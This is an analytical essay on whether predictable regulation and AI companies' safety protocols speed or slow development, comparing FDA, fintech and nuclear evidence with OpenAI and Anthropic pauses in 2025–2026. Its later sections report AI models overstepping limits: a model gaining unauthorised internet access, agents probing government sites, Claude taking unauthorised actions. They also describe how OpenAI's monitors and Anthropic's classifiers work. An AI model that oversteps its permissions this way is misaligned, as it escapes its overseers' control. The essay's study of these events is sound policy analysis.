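The timing of a review is harder to get right. If a company tests only the finished model, it may have to repeat months of training to fix what it finds, and a problem that appears during training can halt the work altogether, as happened in OpenAI's 2026 pauses. Engineers can look for problems earlier by testing small models or partly trained versions of a large one. But a model may gain a dangerous ability only near the end of training, so an early test will miss some of the flaws that matter most. In the formula, moving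 the gate earlier lowers both E and d, and the company gains time only if the drop in E saves more time than the drop in d loses.

The effect of a fixed review may also depend on how new the model's abilities are. Much of a safety review is the same from one model to the next, so the company can reuse its monitoring software, its misuse filters and many of its test questions. It can fix these parts in advance and automate them, and they should get faster with practice. But tests written for the previous model may be too easy to measure a new ability, or may raise an alarm over something harmless. A team that sticks to them could fail to learn about a danger, just as the teams Sethi and Iqbal studied failed to learn about their customers.

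Anthropic avoided this problem in 2024 when it stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, but it gave up some of the clarity that DORA found helpful. A company could keep more of that clarity by leaving only the tests open and setting in advance who decides, by what date, how strong the evidence must be, and what happens if it is inconclusive.

Cooper and Zhao would answer the last question by letting the project continue. That makes sense for a product whose failure costs the company some money and teaches it something, or for an AI feature that the company can watch closely and withdraw within minutes. It makes much less sense for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because the company can't undo the harm after learning of the mistake. A safety case therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer, which means more waiting when the evidence is unclear. An AI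 company can expect a fixed review to save time mostly on familiar, repeated checks, and to slow work on new and dangerous abilities, where it has the most reason to accept the delay.

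## Does predictable regulation speed up regulated industries?

In DORA's 2019 research, software teams did better when they knew the approval steps and expected to get through them in good time. Economists similarly argue that a company should invest sooner if it can predict the government rules it will face. Abiri relies on this argument to claim that clear rules help AI companies move faster. But a predictable rule can still be strict, so the effects of certainty and strictness need to be tested separately.

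### Why companies wait for a rule

Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a project, and a regulator will announce a new rule in a year. Under a lenient rule the project will be worth $150 million, and under a strict one $60 million. The two are equally likely. The company can invest today and take its chances, or wait and build only if the rule turns out to be lenient. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the expected gains in millions are

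*invest now: 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 60 − 100 = 5*

*wait: 0.5 × (150 − 100) ÷ 1.1 ≈ 23*

The company would make money on average by starting today, but it waits to avoid building something worth only $60 million.

Now suppose the regulator fixes the rule today. If the rule makes the project worth $105 million, the average of the two earlier outcomes, the company invests immediately, since waiting would only postpone its $5 million gain. If the rule makes the project worth $60 million, the company never invests. In this example, a predictable rule speeds up investment only if the project is still profitable under it.

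The moderate rule raises the project's chance of being built from 50% to 100% and gets it built a year sooner. But the company's expected gain falls from $23 million to $5 million, because a lenient rule is no longer possible. A company may therefore reasonably prefer that the rule stay undecided, even if a moderate rule would speed up the industry.

The example assumes that the opportunity will still be there next year. Waiting becomes less attractive if a rival is likely to take some of the market in the meantime. If a year's delay would cut the project's value under the lenient rule from $150 million to less than $111 million, the company does better by investing now. Frontier AI companies may well be in this position, which would explain why they keep building while lawmakers argue about the rules.

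The length of a regulatory review also matters, even when it is predictable. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of European device regulation, describes a 2026 economic model in which a longer assessment leaves fewer years of protected sales, because a patent runs from the day of filing. In the model, three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort for the European market by about 13%. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, and most earlier evidence that European delays reduce innovation came from companies' own reports.

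Companies can tolerate a moderate wait for approval. *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies* cites research on new foods in which an approval process of 12 to 18 months still left companies an average return of about 21%, within their usual target of 15–25%. But for genetically modified crops, Smyth, McDonald and Falck-Zepeda found that companies suspended further investment when decisions took more than six years.

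Two studies of medical devices concern the strictness of regulation more than its predictability. Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, found that looser American approval rules led to more and better new devices, especially from small and inexperienced companies, without increasing severe injuries or other serious harm. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the United States with the European Union, which required less testing. They concluded that the stricter American tests gave buyers useful information and that Europe would benefit from more testing. Both studies could be right if only some devices needed the tests. Neither shows what happens when a regulator explains its standard better without changing it.

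### What published criteria did for medical devices

The closest thing to a test comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve high-risk devices such as pacemakers before companies can sell them. Stern examined 847 of these approvals in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), research that became a journal article in 2017. The first device in each product code, the FDA's label for a type of device, spent 7.2 months (34%) longer under review than the first competitor to apply after its approval. The pioneer then had the market to itself for an average of 3.8 years, so the extra wait equaled about 16% of that period.

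Across eight kinds of heart device, Stern found that being first in a product code added five to seven months to approval times, even after allowing for whether the FDA had seen the technology before. The novelty of the technology made no clear difference, so the FDA's need to understand a new technology doesn't seem to explain the delay. For example, the FDA approved its first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997 it gave some defibrillators new product codes because their designs had changed, and the first devices in these codes still took longer, although the reviewers already knew how defibrillators worked.

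That last finding is shaky because, with only eight kinds of device, the margin of error was wide enough to hide an effect of several months.

Stern thinks the main problem was that neither side knew what a good application should contain. Acorn Cardiovascular, for example, believed in 2002 that it was close to approval for a device that helps shrink enlarged hearts. The FDA recommended a much larger trial instead, which took three more years and cost the company $30 million.

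Between 2008 and 2010, the FDA published guidance documents explaining how it would evaluate four groups of heart devices. Approval times fell in all four groups.

| Device | Average months before guidance | Average months after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | 15.4 | 8.8 |
| Other stents | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| Heart valves | 11.8 | 9.0 |
| Catheter ablation devices | 14.3 | 9.4 |

Approval might have been getting faster anyway, so Stern matched these applications with similar ones for heart devices that never received guidance. On this comparison, guidance shortened approval by 6.1 months, or 41%. Other methods gave reductions of eight to ten months.

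This suggests that writing the criteria down helps, but the sample includes only 15 applications made after the guidance came out. Stern counted approved devices, so the data may be missing some slow applications from the later period that had not yet been approved. Clear criteria may also have discouraged companies with weak devices from applying, which would make the average review look faster.

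The FDA also had plenty of experience reviewing similar products before it wrote the guidance. By the time it published criteria for drug-eluting stents in 2008, it had received applications for five and approved four. The study therefore shows what a regulator can gain by writing down lessons its reviewers have already learned, but it is much weaker evidence about criteria written before anyone has reviewed a similar product.

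Stern found no pioneer penalty for new drugs. Approval took about 2% longer for each successive entrant. Drug companies have long known what the FDA expects because nearly every drug goes through the same three phases of trials, whereas device trials can take many forms. This fits Stern's explanation, though other differences between drugs and devices could also contribute to the result.

### Drug reviews before and after the 1992 law

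In the late 1980s, the FDA took an average of 29 months to review a new drug, according to *FDA User Fees* (2023), a brief from ASPE, an office in the US health department. Companies struggled to learn the status of their applications, and patients with AIDS were waiting longer for new drugs than patients abroad. In 1992, Congress passed a law under which drug companies would pay fees and the FDA would aim to answer nine in ten applications within six months for priority drugs and 12 months for the rest. Congress shortened the 12-month deadline to ten months in 1997.

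*Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* gives a median review time of 26.6 months before the law, 12.9 months from 1992 to 2012, and 9.9 months from 2012 to 2022, so most of the improvement came in the first two decades. The trend may have reversed since then. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* reports a median of 11.7 months in 2024 and an increase in missed target dates.

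The fees also paid for a much larger agency, so the deadlines alone may not explain the faster reviews. The FDA's white paper, *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, records that its drug-review staff grew from 1,277 in 1992 to 2,503 in 2004, and that funding rose by more than 225% before adjusting for inflation. Before the law, the FDA couldn't afford a computer for every reviewer. ASPE attributes the long waits of the 1980s mainly to small budgets.

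New applications rose by just over half in roughly the same period, so the FDA gained at most 30% more staff per application. That could still be enough to cut review times in half, because a small increase in capacity can greatly shorten a queue. Suppose an office receives 100 applications a year, can review 100, and has a backlog of 150. Every new applicant waits a year and a half before anyone opens the file. If the office becomes able to review 130 a year, the backlog and the wait disappear in five years, even if no deadline is set.

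The deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) covers 1,034 drugs and controls for the number of FDA staff. After 1992, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, as its deadline arrived, as in the fourth. The approval rate then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth month. There was no such peak before the law.

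We can't tell from this how much of the overall improvement came from the deadlines, because the same law also brought the money and covered every new drug. The FDA can also meet a deadline by sending an application back with objections, so approval may come much later even when the FDA responds on time. The Cato Institute's *How Have User Fees Affected FDA* (2002) explains that the usual measure of review time includes the time companies take to respond to the FDA's requests. This helps explain why the median approval time for standard drugs in 2003 was 13.8 months, despite a ten-month deadline.

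User fees were a good bargain for drug companies. ASPE estimates that the fees make up 0.5% to 2% of the cost of developing a new drug, complex device or preventive vaccine. A company that has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on trials will gladly pay a few million more to start selling a year earlier.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

A deadline can also lead reviewers to cut corners. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. After the FDA found mistakes in the data, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published corrected figures. Of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% (about 13) had severe safety problems, compared with 5% (about 11) of the other 226, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Revised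 study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm*. Carpenter stood by the conclusion and replied that the FDA's records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

The 2011 study extended the data to 2007. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before the deadline had 6.9 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, and 3.3 times the odds of getting a new "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind of label. Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure is especially uncertain.

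Difficult drugs take longer to review, so they may bunch up near the deadline even if nobody rushes. Carpenter and colleagues allowed for each drug's priority status and the number of existing treatments for the same disease. They also compared the near-deadline drugs with drugs approved after a similar time in review before deadlines existed, and still found a difference. These checks make the alternative explanation less convincing, though some drugs are harder to judge for reasons that databases don't record.

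Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggests that the damage may occur in the last weeks of a review, when staff should be working out the label's warnings and the risk management plan. If so, many of these drugs deserved approval but needed a better label. The researchers also accept that faster access to good drugs could outweigh the harm. But a company that counts only the months before approval will overlook the harm a rushed review can cause afterward. In the gate formula from the previous section, a tight deadline lowers review time, *r*, but can also lower *d*, the chance that reviewers catch a serious flaw.

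### Supervised trials for financial start-ups

In 2016, Britain's financial regulator opened a "regulatory sandbox", in which new financial companies could test a product on a limited number of customers under its supervision. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering, and that their chance of raising any rose by about 50%.

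The regulator chose which companies to admit, and promising companies are more likely both to get in and to attract investors. Cornelli and colleagues addressed part of this problem by comparing companies already in the sandbox with similar ones that would enter in later groups. This comparison doesn't rule out an effect of timing, since a company may apply just when it is getting ready to raise money.

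Even if the sandbox caused the extra investment, certainty about the rules may not have been the reason. Investors could have treated admission as a sign of quality. Companies in the sandbox also got regular contact with the regulator's staff, help that a published rule alone wouldn't provide. And the study measured money raised, which is only a rough guide to how fast a company develops its product.

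### Nuclear power stations

Critics of regulation often point to nuclear power as an industry that safety rules made slow and expensive. American regulators kept adding requirements during the 1970s, and after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 they added more, including for plants already half built. Engineers had to revise their designs, and builders sometimes had to redo finished work. The utilities building these plants were like a company in the first example that spends its $100 million early and then gets the strict rule.

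Changing rules were only part of the reason American nuclear plants became more expensive to build. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) examined five decades of construction costs in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*. "Soft" costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. At recent sites, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

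The effects of rules are hard to separate from other causes. If a regulator changes a requirement halfway through a project, a builder may pay hundreds of people to wait while engineers redraw the plans, and that cost will show up as poor productivity. Still, it would be hard to blame regulators for all of the poor productivity.

The evidence on whether standard designs help is mixed, though they should in principle, since a regulator can approve a design once and builders can learn from repeating it. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that later American plants of a given design cost more than the first one. In *Nuclear Reactors' Construction Costs*, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015) found that in France and the United States, experience with a reactor model lowered costs only when the same engineering firm was in charge. They also found that construction went faster when fewer designs were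 being built at once. So a standard design may save little if each site uses a different engineering firm.

The Vogtle plant in Georgia shows that a project can run late and over budget even after most of the rules are settled. In 2012, the American nuclear regulator gave permission to build and operate two reactors there, both of a design it had already certified. They entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than twice the original estimate of roughly $14 billion. Builders had started before the detailed engineering was complete, suppliers delivered faulty parts, and the reactors' designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017.

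### A clock, clear criteria and enough reviewers

People who praise "regulatory certainty" may mean a deadline, published criteria or a well-staffed regulator. These save time in different ways. A simple way to describe the time a company waits for approval is

*total time = wait for a reviewer + rounds × (review time + company's response time)*

Suppose a company waits six months for a reviewer, and each round then takes four months of review and two months for the company to respond. With two rounds, approval takes 6 + 2 × (4 + 2) = 18 months. If the regulator hires enough people to cut the first wait to one month, the total falls to 13 months. If it instead publishes criteria that let companies get the application right in one round, the total falls to 12 months. Doing both cuts it to 7 months.

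Now suppose the regulator only promises a first answer within six months. Nobody opens the file before then, so reviewers must reject it, approve it unread, or take time from other applications. A deadline can still help if reviewers have the time but put off decisions, or if it forces a government to provide the money. The American drug law probably worked partly for the second reason, because it tied the deadlines to the fees.

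The evidence is strongest for having enough reviewers when there is a backlog, and reasonably good for publishing criteria once reviewers have some experience. A deadline makes the date of a decision more predictable, but Carpenter's work suggests it can make the decision worse. None of these measures would have prevented most of Vogtle's delay, which came from construction.

### How much certainty an AI protocol offers

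An AI company that reviews its own models can largely avoid a government-style queue by scheduling reviews well ahead. But the product launch date acts as a deadline even if the company's protocol doesn't set one. People testing a model in the final week before launch may feel much the same pressure as an FDA reviewer in the last month of a six-month review. A minimum testing period could protect them, though it would also slow releases somewhat.

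The criteria are harder to settle. The FDA could write useful guidance for stents because it had already reviewed several that worked in much the same way. AI companies have tested several generations of models for help with biological weapons, but they have much less experience with models that might sabotage research or automate it. Westover's objection, that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case, is hardest to answer for these newer risks. If a company sets precise criteria for these risks too early, it may have to change them after its engineers have built the safeguards, just as the nuclear industry had to deal with rules that changed during construction.

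AI protocols already change often. Anthropic released five versions of its protocol in 2026, about two months apart on average, while a frontier model can take longer than that to train, test and release. If a team needs six months to build a safeguard for a threshold that may soon move, it has a good reason to wait, like the company in the first example. An AI company could reduce this problem by letting any model already in training finish under the old version, unless the revision fixes a serious danger.

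Frequent revision can also create the wrong kind of certainty. If staff learn that their company always relaxes a threshold when a model gets close to it, they can plan on the protocol never stopping them. Development may then go faster, but only because the company has stopped enforcing its rule. Requiring an outside body to approve major changes would make the protocol more credible, but mistakes would take longer to fix.

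Even a stable protocol might increase frontier companies' investment less than the waiting example suggests. These companies face close rivals and fear losing a year, so uncertain rules probably don't hold back much of their spending. Their gains would have to come mainly from fewer rounds of argument and less rebuilding.

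## What AI companies' own protocols have cost and delayed

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training while they strengthened their safeguards, and both delayed releases. These halts and delays are the most direct evidence of how much safety protocols slow development in practice, although most of them had causes other than the protocols.

A company may stop because a written rule requires it, because something has gone wrong, or because its executives decide to. The stop may delay training, staff use or public release. The table sorts the main stops of 2025 and 2026 by their cause and by what they delayed.

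| When | Company | What stopped | Trigger | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Release of an open-weight model | Discretion | Release |
| April–June 2026 | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | Discretion | Release |
| Summer 2026, two weeks | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Incident | Training |
| Summer 2026, several weeks | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Incident | Training |
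| From August 7, 2026 | OpenAI | Work on Astra that fell short of new security standards | Written rule | All three |
| Until August 28, 2026 | OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Incident and written rule | Training |
| September 20 – October 1, 2026 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Incident | Training |
| Announced September 28, 2026 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Discretion | Release |
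| Announced November 30, 2026 | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Discretion | Release |
| Announced November 30, 2026 | Anthropic | Full staff use of one frontier model | Discretion | Staff use |
| November 2026 – January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Discretion | Training |

Written rules clearly required only one of these eleven stops and partly explain another. Three followed incidents, and executives chose the remaining six. The list is probably incomplete, because companies decide which stops to announce.

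It also leaves out cases where a government stepped in. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that in June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable, a version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards. A week before Fable's release, President Trump had signed an order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. A company's own protocol does little to prevent that kind of delay unless officials trust the protocol.

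### The rule that slowed Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards and security standards, as Fortune (2026) reported in July.

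OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* described the slowdown as required by the framework and noted that it could also delay the release. On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and said its safeguards were now good enough for release. The weeks of delay were therefore not caused by a false alarm.

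OpenAI had decided in advance when it would have to stop, but not the conditions for starting again. Its framework required it to write standards for a Critical model, and in August it still had to write and then meet them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company defining stronger security requirements over several weeks and moving its research workloads into environments that met them. On August 18, "a significant number" of Astra workloads were still on hold.

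The case is therefore a poor test of a fully fixed protocol, since OpenAI improvised the second half. It could have saved some of this time by writing the standards a year earlier and building the secure environments before it had a model that needed them. The requirements it settled on included stronger isolation, less internet access and wider monitoring, none of which depended on knowing exactly what Astra could do. OpenAI would have found it harder to decide in 2025 how much evidence of good behaviour Astra should have to show. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* pointed out that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical.

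The rule also left room for dispute about when it applied. After the Hugging Face hack in July, safety experts asked in Fortune whether OpenAI had already crossed the rule's threshold. OpenAI had rated its best model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, and said Astra played no part in the incident. If OpenAI had crossed the threshold, it carried on for a couple of weeks after the rule should have stopped it.

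### Stops that followed incidents

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, before it had reached any conclusion about Astra. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Safety and alignment work moved to the new environments first, so some capabilities research had to wait longer.

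OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. Other research and work on customer products continued.

The cause of the two-week pause is not entirely clear. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and it gave the Astra finding as a second reason. But one of its engineers had already told a security conference, in the same week as that finding, that OpenAI was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". In its September account, OpenAI wrote that it paused after the Hugging Face incident to harden its training systems. The incident seems to have been the main trigger, with the written rule adding pressure.

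OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it ran smaller experiments, checked its safeguards and gathered evidence that the model would behave as intended. It restarted the run on August 28. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1.

Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to Fortune (2026). It also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of models before release and briefly stopped its own, Gizmodo reported. Anthropic disclosed the training pause about two weeks after saying, in mid-August, that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios had contrasted that statement with OpenAI's decision to stop. Until the disclosure, a comparison of the two companies would have wrongly suggested that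 only OpenAI had slowed down.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to product work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic hadn't planned the pause in advance but did set criteria for ending it, roughly the reverse of what OpenAI did with Astra. Engineers can work toward set criteria, but they can't easily tell how close they are to resuming if that depends on executives feeling confident.

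OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again on September 20, after a research model gained internet access that it was not supposed to have. OpenAI said the pause covered training and evaluation and lasted until October 1. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that it was the second in three months. OpenAI also decided not to restart the affected training run, the Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). It planned to begin a new run with more work on alignment. ChatGPT and other public products continued as usual.

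The 11 days therefore understate the delay from the September incident. A company that abandons a run after a month of training loses much of that month as well as the length of the pause. It may still keep the data, code and lessons from the run. OpenAI has not published enough to estimate the total time lost.

During the September pause, OpenAI called for safety documentation on frontier reinforcement learning runs and said it was working on a framework to make this standard practice. Incidents at the company led to new rules at least as often as existing rules caused it to stop work.

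### Stops that executives chose

The discretionary stops mostly affected releases. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed for the second time an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company needed to run more safety tests and did not know how long they would take (Somatirtha, *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model*). Extra caution made sense because a company cannot take back a model that people have downloaded.

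In April 2026, according to The Next Web, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too powerful for public release because the model had found thousands of software flaws in internal tests. A safer version came out in June. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy concerns cyberattacks, so the company held back Mythos over a danger for which it had no comparable written threshold. The decision delayed public release by about two months but did not itself stop Anthropic from training its next model.

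In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI did not publish the standard it used, so outsiders can't tell whether the model failed a fixed test or executives made a judgement. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers seem to have waited about a month longer for a new Astra model. They may have got a better one, since a model that oversteps its instructions is unreliable.

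On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. It had also limited staff use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Chief executive Dario Amodei called these delays "costly" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

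In the third delay, Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that the delay could grow if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January.

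The six-week delay probably sets research back by less than six weeks, because Anthropic can use the chips for smaller experiments or to serve customers in the meantime. But *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to alignment and other safety work. If they stay in their new jobs after January, capability research will lose their time beyond the official delay.

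Anthropic said it had only recently decided to require this higher standard. A pre-committed protocol is supposed to spare a company from changing the standard just before a large run, even to improve it. Anthropic had presumably planned to start in November, and announcing the standard in the spring would have given its security engineers six more months to meet it.

### What the new monitoring costs

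OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It said monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference being monitored, the one figure it gave that outsiders can use.

OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the inference it covers, so it adds less than 20% to the company's total. The company requires it for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it monitors all inference with tools. If half of a company's computing goes to monitored inference, monitoring adds 10% to the total (0.2 × 0.5), and a company that can't get more chips can do about 91% of the work it did before (1 ÷ 1.1). If only a tenth goes to monitored inference, it can still do about 98%. OpenAI has not said what share of its computing is monitored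 inference, and the overhead varies a good deal between workloads.

In this monitoring, small detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token, or piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of an important security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

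This is a much better example of a pre-committed protocol than the rule on Critical models because it sets the trigger, the deadline and the action, which should keep arguments short. False alarms (the *f·w* term in the gate formula) could still waste a lot of time if they are common, and OpenAI has not published how often they happen.

Money seems to have been a smaller problem than time. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. If so, monitoring reduces either OpenAI's margins or the computing it has for other work.

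### Have misuse filters become cheaper?

Anthropic's misuse classifiers are the best available test of the weak Porter hypothesis in AI. The company published the first version, Constitutional Classifiers, in early 2025. In its tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and made it refuse about an additional 0.38% of users' ordinary requests.

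In January 2026 Anthropic described a new version that added about 1% to computing costs and wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests. The added computing cost had fallen by more than 95% in about a year. Anthropic also found the new version harder to break, so the savings did not come from weaker protection.

Most of the saving came from checking in two steps. A small detector reads the model's internal activity in every conversation, and a larger classifier examines only the suspicious ones:

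*added cost = cheap check + share sent on × full check*

For example, if the cheap check costs 0.5% of the price of an answer and sends 2% of conversations to the full check, which costs 25%, the total is 0.5% + 0.02 × 25%, or 1%. OpenAI's new monitoring works on the same principle, so its 20% overhead may fall too.

Anthropic's protocol probably contributed to the fall in the cost of its filters. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with biological and similar weapons. From then on it had to run strong filters on a major product and pay for them every day. But any company that could cut nearly a fifth from the cost of running its model would want to, whether or not a rule had created that cost. No similar safeguard outside the protocol is available for comparison, so nobody can say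 how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

The saving also offers little support for the strong version. Anthropic's filter now costs much less to run than the first one did, but still more than having no filter at all. Ten months after describing the cheaper version, Anthropic held back new models because its classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Although the same level of protection cost less than before, Anthropic now thought a higher level was necessary.

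### Pressure to test less and promise less

Companies have also saved time by shortening their safety tests. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models for dangerous abilities. Some testers of o3 had less than a week, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

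Both accounts could be true. Automated tests are faster, and a company that runs the same review many times should get quicker at it. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. A week-long test would miss an ability that takes skilled people two months to find. The shorter schedule brought the release forward, but any resulting harm or repairs would have come later and been hard to trace back to the shorter testing.

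A few days after that report, OpenAI added the clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause. Firstpost reported that the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

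Anthropic argued in its new policy that a careful company which pauses alone may leave the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Futurism) and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument is reasonable if rivals keep going and the pause is long. It is much less convincing for a pause of a few weeks, which would leave the careful company close to the frontier.

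Critics replied that a promise that doesn't hold under competition does nothing in the situation it was made for. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited the February change, among other complaints. Its signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so their reasons for objecting probably differed.

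The companies' actions later in 2026 complicate both positions. OpenAI stopped some of its training in August without waiting for its rivals and remained one of the leading companies. Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause when it paused training that summer and then delayed pretraining by six weeks. A company can evidently stop briefly on its own and stay competitive, which weakens Anthropic's case for removing the commitment. But Anthropic also stopped without a firm commitment, so critics who expected it to race ahead regardless were too pessimistic about those months.

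The difference matters more for planning. Under the old policy, a customer, investor or rival could have predicted a stop from the model's abilities and the state of the safeguards, but now they have to guess what Anthropic's executives will decide. The company still bears the cost of pausing, without some of the regulatory certainty that is supposed to make a protocol worth having.

### Is the budget a good measure of the cost?

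The writer Scott Alexander has argued that AI safety rules would not make the United States fall behind China, partly because they would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training. According to the essayist Rohit Krishnan's reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* (Strange Loop Canon), Alexander compared about $25 million for testing with about $25 billion for training runs. That is 0.1%, so his upper limit allows for costs 10 to 20 times as large as the testing. Alexander also thinks that American companies have roughly ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which would make a 1–2% cost unimportant.

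Krishnan accepts most of these points but disagrees with how Alexander measures the cost. A safety team can be cheap to employ and still slow down everyone who has to deal with it. Krishnan's example is Facebook's legal department. It has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but he says it strains the business far more than that share suggests. He expects safety rules to accumulate and to have the same effect, by requiring more coordination, creating legal uncertainty and affecting the kind of people a company can hire.

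The example is plausible, but Krishnan does not measure the strain. He also concedes that Facebook presumably keeps its lawyers because they prevent enough trouble to justify it. DORA's surveys of software teams, which linked outside approval to slower delivery, are better evidence for his view.

The events of 2026 partly support Krishnan. OpenAI's investigation cost at most about $15 million in computing, less than 0.1% of a $25 billion training budget. But a company that stops a piece of research for two weeks loses about 4% of that year's time on it, and this loss doesn't appear in the safety budget. Monitoring alone also costs more than 1–2% if it covers more than a small part of a company's work. This doesn't refute Alexander, whose estimate was for proposed rules that consisted mainly of testing and disclosure.

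The same events fit Krishnan's explanation less well. He blames committees, lawyers and caution, but OpenAI and Anthropic lost much of their time in the summer because engineers had to rebuild the systems around models that had done things they shouldn't have. Alexander had suggested that safety work might even help American companies, and Krishnan agrees that much of it is ordinary engineering that a company would need in order to sell a good product. On that view, the summer's delays happened partly because the companies had done too little safety work.

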